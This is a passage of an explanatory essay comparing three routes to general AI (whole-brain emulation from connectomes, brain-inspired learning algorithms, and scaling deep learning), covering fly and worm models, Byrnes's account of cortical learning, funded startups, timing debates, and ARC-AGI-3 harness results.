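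Progress on mapping and recording differs greatly between animals. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several animals | about 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain |
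| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, or 1.4% |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | about 100 with one probe |

### The worm that nobody has emulated

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, or 300 by some counts. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They had to combine slices from five animals. Later maps of single worms showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

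Four decades later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and links them to a simulated body, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, so the wiring alone did not determine the result. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm.

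The worm's nervous system is small enough to simulate on a home computer, so the failure comes from a lack of data, not computing power. The worm bends and twists as it moves, which makes its neurons hard to follow under a microscope, and no laboratory has recorded 90% of them at once. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at best. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how the error fell with more data, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

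### What the fly's wiring predicted

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took about 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley turned the map into a working model with very few additions. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and set the effect of neuron j on neuron i to

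$$w_{ij} = W_{syn}\,s_j\,n_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, and s is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a scale factor, the same for the whole brain, and the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

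The team then activated taste neurons and touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae in the model to predict which other neurons would respond and which would be needed for feeding and grooming. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. The model also led the team to discover that one little-known type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

This is the best evidence so far that wiring carries much of the information needed to predict a brain's behaviour, because the team fitted almost no parameters. But the team tested the model on two simple, well-studied behaviours, and had used one of them to set W. The model neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire all the time. The model also leaves out gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically, and chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*,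 notes that the simulated fly did not fly, socialise, learn or sing.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports Eon's claim to have connected a complete emulation of the brain to a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, an emulation research group, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

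Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. It describes the work as a combination of published components, chiefly Shiu's brain model and an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as a touch of sugar or virtual dust into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model and moves the body. Shiu worked on the project, owns shares in Eon and is one of the five people who wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

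The weak point is the connection between brain and body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon Systems used only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate how real flies walk, move the legs. Eon calls the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing.

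Two weeks after the announcement, another team showed that a lifelike walk proves little about a connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the team's preprint, in which a neural network based on the worm's connectome controlled a simulated fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. In Eon's fly, too, the leg movements come from trained controllers, and the connectome at most determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats. Shiu's model had already linked sugar to feeding and antennal touch to grooming without a body, so the video added little evidence about the brain. Scrambling the wiring and checking whether the behaviour broke down would be more informative.

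Carboncopies wants the field to agree on success criteria before anyone makes the next such claim. Better maps would also help. A connectome of the fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. It shows many local circuits in the body working together to coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. A model of the brain alone leaves out those circuits.

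### What a mouse or human map would cost

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium published it in 2025, and it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. The consortium first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the region while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with activity in the same animal. People had corrected about 1,700 axons by January 2025, and the proofreading is far from finished.

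Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks a complete map could be made in about five years for $100 million. His plan relies on expansion microscopy, on protein labels from the nonprofit E11 Bio that give each neuron its own colour, and on PATHFINDER, a Google program that speeds up tracing and proofreading.

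That estimate looks optimistic. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours. If a person has to work for all of those hours, $100 million would pay about $15 an hour and leave nothing for imaging. To meet the estimate, the coloured labels would have to remove most of the remaining human work. They made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in a test on a small piece of mouse brain, but nobody has used them on a whole brain.

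Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. Schons's figure implies $1.43 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, or $270 billion if cost grows with brain volume instead of the number of neurons. Imaging one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, at least 1.4 million times as much data as for the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024.

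### Simulations at human scale

Two teams have simulated networks with roughly as many neurons as the human brain or the cerebellum, the part of the brain with the most neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues ran a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K supercomputer. It reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes and ran 578 times slower than real time. Later, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Schons, the run simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

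Neither team had a human connectome. The Fudan team inferred the wiring from scans of one member's brain, which were divided into cubes three millimetres wide. Each cube holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans do not show how individual neurons connect. The model had several times fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain. The team adjusted the model until its activity resembled that person's scans, and the correlation across the cortex reached 0.75. Since the scans average over so many cells, a network with quite different wiring could match them equally well. The simulation showed that a supercomputer can simulate this many model neurons, but it did not reproduce memory, language or learning.

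It also used far more power than a brain does. If each chip drew 250 watts, a typical figure for such hardware, the cluster would have used about 3.5 megawatts, or 175,000 times as much, and it ran far more slowly.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The main objection to emulation is that a connectome shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. It does not directly give the strength of a synapse, the chemical signals that reach it or the rules by which it changes. Supporters reply that researchers can infer or measure what is missing, an argument that is much stronger for synaptic strengths than for learning.

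Shiu's model suggests that counting synapses gives a usable estimate of connection strength, at least for simple behaviours. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a connectome and found the unknown connection strengths and response times by training the model to detect motion in film clips. Its neurons developed the same preferences for particular directions of movement as the corresponding neurons in real flies. These results depended heavily on correct wiring, so training alone does not explain them.

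This method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for. They could train a model of the fly's motion detectors because the task was obvious, but nobody can state the task of the whole human cortex precisely enough to train on. Filling the gaps this way requires understanding the brain, which emulation was supposed to avoid.

Fitting a model to recordings avoids that problem, but many combinations of settings can produce the same activity. The Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and tuned it to match recorded firing rates. A later study found that the model did not match another measurement, the pattern of electrical currents through the layers of the cortex. To match that pattern, the model needed new connection strengths and additional feedback.

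Researchers can narrow the possibilities by stimulating one neuron and measuring its effect on others. Francesco Randi and colleagues did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often took routes that could not be predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that act in this way. Biologists have matched peptides to the receptors they activate in 461 cases, so the chemical network can be measured, but no simulation of the worm includes it yet.

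A fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. Dean Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only the 0.01% that share a synapse, about 2 million pairs. This assumes that unconnected neurons hardly affect one another. Randi's results make that doubtful for the worm, although the worm may rely on signals between unconnected neurons more than other animals do.

New microscopy can recover some of the chemistry from dead tissue. Software can predict from electron microscope images which transmitter a neuron releases, and expansion microscopy has shown more than 20 kinds of protein in one piece of mouse brain. But even a perfect map of a dead brain, which may record what past learning did to the synapses, does not show how they would change next. For that, researchers need to watch synapses in living animals as they learn, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial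 dataset of this kind even for the zebrafish larva.

Emulation researchers disagree about whether an emulation must include changes in wiring due to activity. Schons says any viable emulation must, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the longer report, does not list such changes among the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. An emulation that cannot learn would still be useful for studying a circuit or a disease. It would fall short as a route to general intelligence, because an emulated person could use old knowledge but could not learn an unfamiliar job.

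### Why measurement is the harder obstacle

Computers have long been powerful enough to simulate small brains. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, and that today's gaming hardware can simulate a fly's brain. If computing power were the main obstacle, good emulations of both animals would already exist.

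He estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 20 graphics chips. A human brain would take about 20,000, roughly the number in a large data centre. The chips would spend most of their time moving data, because memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The Fudan cluster had about 0.2 petabytes, a gap that could be closed with more hardware and no new discovery.

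Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can record the activity of individual neurons only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings measure about a million neurons twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 7,000 times as much data, most of it from tissue too deep for the microscopes. In people, researchers cannot add the genes this imaging requires, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

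Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to complete emulations of worms, fish and flies first, because researchers can measure both wiring and activity in these animals. They hope this work will yield rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and proteins, which they could then apply to mammals. The plan fails if the rules do not carry over from flies to mice, and no one has tested that. If the rules turn out to depend on individual molecules, computing power could also become a serious limit, because estimates of the arithmetic needed rise steeply with the level of detail. Measuring those molecules throughout a brain would also be harder than anything researchers have tried so far.

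Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Schons thinks the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years and a human one within a few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar timescale for humans. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulations would make advanced AI safer, but he is less sure of that now because AI is developing so quickly.

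## The case for new algorithms drawn from neuroscience

Emulation would copy a brain without explaining it. Other researchers want to understand how the brain learns, so that programmers can implement its learning method on ordinary chips. They think today's AI uses the wrong learning method, and that adding data and chips is an expensive way to compensate.

Supporters of new algorithms drawn from neuroscience point to how much a single brain design can do. People with much the same brain as their ancestors on the African savannah invented farming, physics and spacecraft. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without an engineering team first collecting training data for that robot. Since a brain can learn this way, supporters infer that a program could too.

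### Byrnes's account of how the brain learns

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, has developed one of the most detailed versions of this view. He set out the neuroscience in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), and his forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He hopes nobody builds brain-like AGI soon, because he expects it to be very dangerous.

Byrnes begins with the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which contains about 100 million small repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start from random connections, so a child's cortex has to learn to see, speak and plan. Studies of unusual brains support this. When neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the pathway that normally handles hearing, the auditory cortex developed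 responses to visual patterns. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Regions of the cortex differ in the thickness of their layers and the mix of their cells, which Byrnes interprets as different settings of one algorithm.

The size of the genome provides another argument. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than 16,000 for every bit. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each synapse, and much of what an adult knows must come from learning. Byrnes also infers that the learning algorithm is fairly simple, since the same genome has to describe the rest of the body. This inference is weaker, because even a 50-megabyte program can be extremely complicated and take people a very long time to work out.

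A learner that only models the world has no motivation to act. Byrnes attributes motivation to older brain regions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolved circuits respond to food, pain and other people. In his account, these regions supply rewards to the parts that learn from scratch, which he estimates make up about 96% of the brain's volume.

Together, the two parts carry out model-based reinforcement learning. Suppose a hungry person thinks of walking to the kitchen. The cortex predicts what would happen, and other learned circuits estimate how rewarding that would be. If the estimate is high enough, the person gets up. If the outcome differs from the estimate, the brain corrects it. Computer scientists write the size of the surprise as

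$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

V(s) is the value the learner expected from its old situation, r is the reward just received, and V(s′) is the value it expects from its new situation. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the person expected a value of 2, has eaten nothing yet (r = 0), and finds a meal worth 5, then with γ = 0.9 the surprise is 2.5, and the kitchen will seem more attractive next time. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found in the 1990s that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys is much like δ. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, and stopped responding to the juice once a signal reliably predicted it. This is good evidence that brains learn from errors in predicting reward, but it does not explain how the cortex builds its model of the world.

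A language model gets most of its ability by predicting what people wrote. Byrnes argues that this imitation makes the model useful early but ties it to what people already know. He contrasts the model with children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a sign language.

That example may reflect the training method more than the limits of artificial networks. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel placed small networks in a simulated world and gave them goals that required cooperation, a set of symbols with no preset meanings, and no human text. The networks began to use strings of symbols with consistent meanings. The language was tiny, but ordinary deep learning produced it when the networks had to cooperate rather than imitate people.

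Developers now also train language models by rewarding correct answers on problems whose answers a program can check. Byrnes doubts that this can turn a model that imitates into one that keeps acquiring skills after release. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that companies freeze their models mainly for practical reasons, because they release new ones every few months and would need a separate copy for each customer if the models kept learning. Another reader said that continual learning is of little use without sample efficiency, because an AI worker that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five to ten.

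### Built-in rewards and cortical columns

People who accept much of this view disagree about which part AI lacks. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the nonprofit Convergent Research, emphasises the brain's rewards. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain reduces errors much as an artificial network does, but uses many measures of error, which vary between regions and change as a child grows. A language model's main training uses only one, the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that much of evolution's work went into encoding these measures and rewards in the genome, where they act like a curriculum.

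The genome cannot specify what an exam or a job interview is, so this theory has to explain why people care about them. Byrnes and Marblestone both propose that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. For example, an innate circuit might make a person flinch at something small that scuttles. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex is representing at the time. After a few encounters, that part also responds to the words "there's a spider on your back", even though the genome does not encode English. In this way, a few crude detectors could attach rewards to abstract ideas.

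Atlases of the mouse brain from 2023 fit Marblestone's thesis, showing far more types of neuron in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex. A general learning system can repeat a few cell types many times, while each instinct may need special wiring. This evidence is indirect, however, because these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need specialised cells too.

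Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot and founded the research company Numenta, looks to the cortex for what AI is missing. His Thousand Brains theory builds on Vernon Mountcastle's 1970s proposal that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 columns, each containing hundreds of the smaller units that Byrnes counts. He thinks every column learns complete models of objects.

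A finger touching a cup feels only an edge or a curve. According to Hawkins, a column combines that sensation with the finger's location relative to the cup to learn where each feature is. One finger has to move around to identify the cup. Several fingers can do it in one grasp, because each sends different input to its own columns, and the columns then vote on what the object is. Hawkins bases this idea on grid cells, which track an animal's position in a room, and proposes that similar cells exist throughout the cortex. Neuroscientists have not settled whether they do.

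Hawkins sees no need to copy the older regions of the brain, and expects designers to give machines their goals. Byrnes considers giving them goals the hardest part, because the rewards determine what a machine will learn to pursue.

The disagreement affects how much engineers would have to change. If rewards are the main thing missing, they might be able to add them to the networks they already have. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. If Hawkins or Byrnes is right, engineers also need a new learning algorithm.

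### The companies betting on a better learner

Hawkins wants to reuse specific mechanisms from the brain. Byrnes expects a successful AI to share the brain's learning method and overall design, but not its cells or spikes. Others treat the brain only as proof that better learning is possible and would accept any method that achieves it. Investors backed both approaches in 2026.

Flourish is trying to copy the brain's mechanisms. Its founders are Thomas Reardon, who led the development of Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later worked on neural interfaces at Meta, and Rob Williams, a former vice-president of Amazon. The company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). Reardon told Wired that he wanted to build a synthetic brain that uses 50 watts or less. In its pitch to investors,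 the company promised the energy use of a human brain, about 20 watts. Flourish admitted in June that it had no results to show yet, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Wired's report.

Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns and hopes to turn the principles it finds into designs for silicon chips, according to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report. But such images do not show the rules by which synapses change, and a company looking for a learning algorithm needs those rules most. Flourish expects a full counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years. It is first designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, so that AI models can learn while people are using them.

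The startup Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Its researchers are looking for new measures of error and might replace gradient descent altogether. The founders, Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, take inspiration from the brain but are not committed to imitating neurons, according to Blasting News' *Flapping Airplanes* (2026). They expect data-efficient models to be most useful in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics and science. Flapping Airplanes started the year with $180 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it raised another $1 billion in October, at four times its January valuation.

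Core Automation wants to build models that need 100 times less data than current models and learn continuously from experience. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, was a senior researcher at OpenAI and says he left because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. He thinks current designs can still improve but have limits. According to The Decoder, he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion in funding in January. If Flapping Airplanes' estimate is right, a model that met Core Automation's goal would still need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person.

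The early accounts of Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation describe the companies' aims but report no trained model or test result. The funding shows that investors think a better learner is possible and valuable, but it is not evidence that any of the three companies has found one.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Several newer network designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, roughly match the transformer, the design behind most language models, but don't clearly beat it. Companies have also spent billions of dollars on AI research, so one might expect somebody to have found a far better method if it existed. Some people conclude that most of the remaining gains must come from scale. However, all these designs may share the same weakness, since developers train them on the same text in much the same way.

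Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely appear many years after they first became possible. The exceptions he offers, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, are weak precedents because nobody was spending billions to find them. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is better. Mathematicians have wanted a proof for more than 160 years, and their failure to find one does not show that no proof exists, or even that the proof must be long.

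Byrnes's main reply is that the human cortex already runs a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. This is a strong argument that a better method exists, but it gives little basis for predicting how soon anyone will find it. Byrnes notes that dozens of theories about the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toys with no practical use. Neuroscientists could have most of the right facts and lack one organising idea, or they could be missing many separate pieces.

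Other critics accept that a better method exists but expect it to arrive gradually. Byrnes associates this view with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, someone will probably have a crude brain-like learner, perhaps combined with a language model, before anyone has a complete one, and companies will then improve it in public for years. Flourish's planned memory system would fit this pattern.

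Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle kept slowing researchers down between the first useful version and a superhuman one, and he cannot see what that obstacle would be. A language model is useful early because it can imitate. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out from experience, so it would look like a toy until it could use language and reason about ideas, and by then researchers would have solved the hard part. He guesses that going from the first impressive system to one far beyond human ability would take at most two years and perhaps 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that language models improve through a long series of small steps largely because they rely on data and computing power, and that a brain-like method would not share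 this reliance.

Slow experiments may be the missing obstacle. If a learning algorithm needs the equivalent of a childhood before researchers can tell whether a change helped, each test could take a long time. Byrnes expects developers to cut training time to a couple of weeks by speeding up the program and running many copies in parallel, but nobody can test this until the algorithm exists.

He compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better takes very little more. The history of Go only partly supports him. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, began with random moves and within three days overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. However, Go programs had taken much of the previous decade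 to reach strong amateur level, and the first AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so people following the field saw several intermediate steps before the sudden one.

### An estimate from the age of current methods

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, argues that the need for a new method does not mean general intelligence must be far away. Alexander asks how deep the change would have to be. He expects general intelligence to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, usually object to language models, which are a more recent development.

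Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One formula for the chance that the next change of the same size takes longer than t years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the formula gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same formula gives an even chance of an advance of that size within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The earlier date in each pair is about when many people expect language models alone to reach general intelligence.

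The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer is more than 27 years away, and the same chance that the next one as large as deep learning is more than 48 years away. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than this because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI may start to help. But the formula counts any advance of a given size, while general intelligence might require one particular advance, or several. The formula is a reasonable argument against being confident that a new method is decades away, but a poor basis for a precise forecast.

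Alexander also expects the leading companies to change course quickly if they have to. He argues that a company has little reason to risk its money on something else while larger language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he thinks, they would all spend a few months trying the available alternatives, and one of those alternatives would work. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander says that most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. His argument assumes that a workable idea already exists and that it can make good use of those data centres.

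Alexander expects a new method to continue progress from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a sudden jump, and thinks a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train and run a human-level AI.

### Why Byrnes and Bouchard disagree about timing and risk

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes sceptically about AI forecasts, agrees with Byrnes that scaling language models will not produce general intelligence and that something fundamental is missing. In October 2025 Bouchard estimated the chance of general intelligence within seven years at well below 0.1%. Byrnes thinks a new method will probably produce AI that far exceeds human ability in 5 to 25 years, although he stresses that nobody knows.

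When Bouchard and Byrnes debated this online, they argued mostly about how long it would take to get from a new idea to a working system. Bouchard considered seven years extremely unlikely. Byrnes pointed out that language models had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing difficult professional and academic exams by 2025. He said hardly anyone in 2018 would have believed a forecast of that progress, so nobody should rule out a similar rise over another seven years. He added that the right idea might already be in a little-known paper, in which case part of the seven years has passed. He would have had little objection to an estimate below 20%.

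Bouchard replied that other precedents were much slower. The mathematics behind backpropagation dates from 1970, about four decades before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012. LeCun has said that his plan for human-level AI, published in 2022, would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Bouchard acknowledged that the judgment about seven years rested mainly on intuition.

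Neither set of precedents settles the question. Slow computers and a shortage of data held back deep learning for much of those four decades, and a new method today would start with better hardware and software. But language models rose quickly because the internet supplied a vast amount of text to imitate, and a brain-like learner could not take that shortcut. Bouchard also argued that it is hard to get funding for unusual ideas. That argument is less convincing after 2026, when Flourish and Flapping Airplanes alone raised almost $1.7 billion.

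They also draw different conclusions about risk. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superhuman AI once the method was known, and monitoring a few giant data centres would do little to stop them. There might be almost no warning, so he wants researchers to work on safety before the method looks important. He says this work would be urgent even if the danger were 25 years away, just as people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement.

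Bouchard treats preparation and timing as separate questions, but doubts that anyone can choose useful precautions without knowing what kind of machine to expect, and worries that some precautions could make matters worse. Byrnes thinks researchers can already work from specific proposals. Before anyone knew whether LeCun's 2022 plan would work, Byrnes wrote a critique arguing that it offered no way to keep the resulting AI's goals compatible with human interests.

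## The case for scaling deep learning without copying the brain

Supporters of scaling doubt that general intelligence requires a new learning method, let alone the brain's. Neural networks have improved for more than a decade as developers gave them more data and computing power, and supporters expect further increases to produce most of the missing abilities. They also expect to find better designs than today's by experimenting on large models, without studying neurons.

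### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that for 70 years AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first but later held it back. As computation got cheaper, a more general program that could use more of it eventually did better. He names two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation: search, which works through many possible actions, and learning.

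The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Programs beat Go champions about 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and cylinders, but researchers later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

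These examples favour letting machines learn over programming in what people know. They are much weaker evidence against copying how the brain learns, because the brain's learning algorithm might be a general method that improves with computation. Sutton wants researchers to build in only methods that let a machine make its own discoveries, and Byrnes could agree. The examples also cannot show that training on text by backpropagation is the best way to learn.

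Supporters of scaling also compare AI with aircraft. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but a bird's wings supply both lift and thrust, while successful aeroplanes have fixed wings and an engine. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine needs spikes or living cells, but it is less helpful on whether a machine must learn the way the brain does. The Wright brothers could measure the lift of a wing in a wind tunnel, so they knew which features of a bird they could ignore. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that shows which features of the brain can be ignored, so it is unclear whether its learning method is dispensable, like feathers, or necessary, like the shape of the wing.

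### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a program learns something new from a few examples. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, the best models solved a few percent of it. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

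ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, is a set of short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games. AI models' scores rose from almost zero within months, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory.

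| Model | Standard harness | Harness with more memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | tripled in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% in the harness developer's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two lowest scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the result for Opus 5 with a different harness comes from Strands Agents, the maker of that harness. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The harness used for Astra's higher score, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these two features helped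 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The 99.9% may be more relevant for a comparison with people, since they also remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play a game. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone. Memory clearly mattered more to Astra's performance than extra reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, but never more than 62.7% with the standard harness.

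Astra also learned from little experience within each game. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a striking result for sample efficiency, but the action count excludes what the model learned in training. Developers can also practise on the public games, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the format. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses to play one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

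Before anyone had mastered ARC-AGI-3, its designers said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and they still think so. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. But Astra worked out the rules of many unfamiliar games, which a model that had only memorised answers could not have done. Its success answers the common criticism that language models can only repeat patterns from their training.

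### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It first times skilled people on each task. Then it fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

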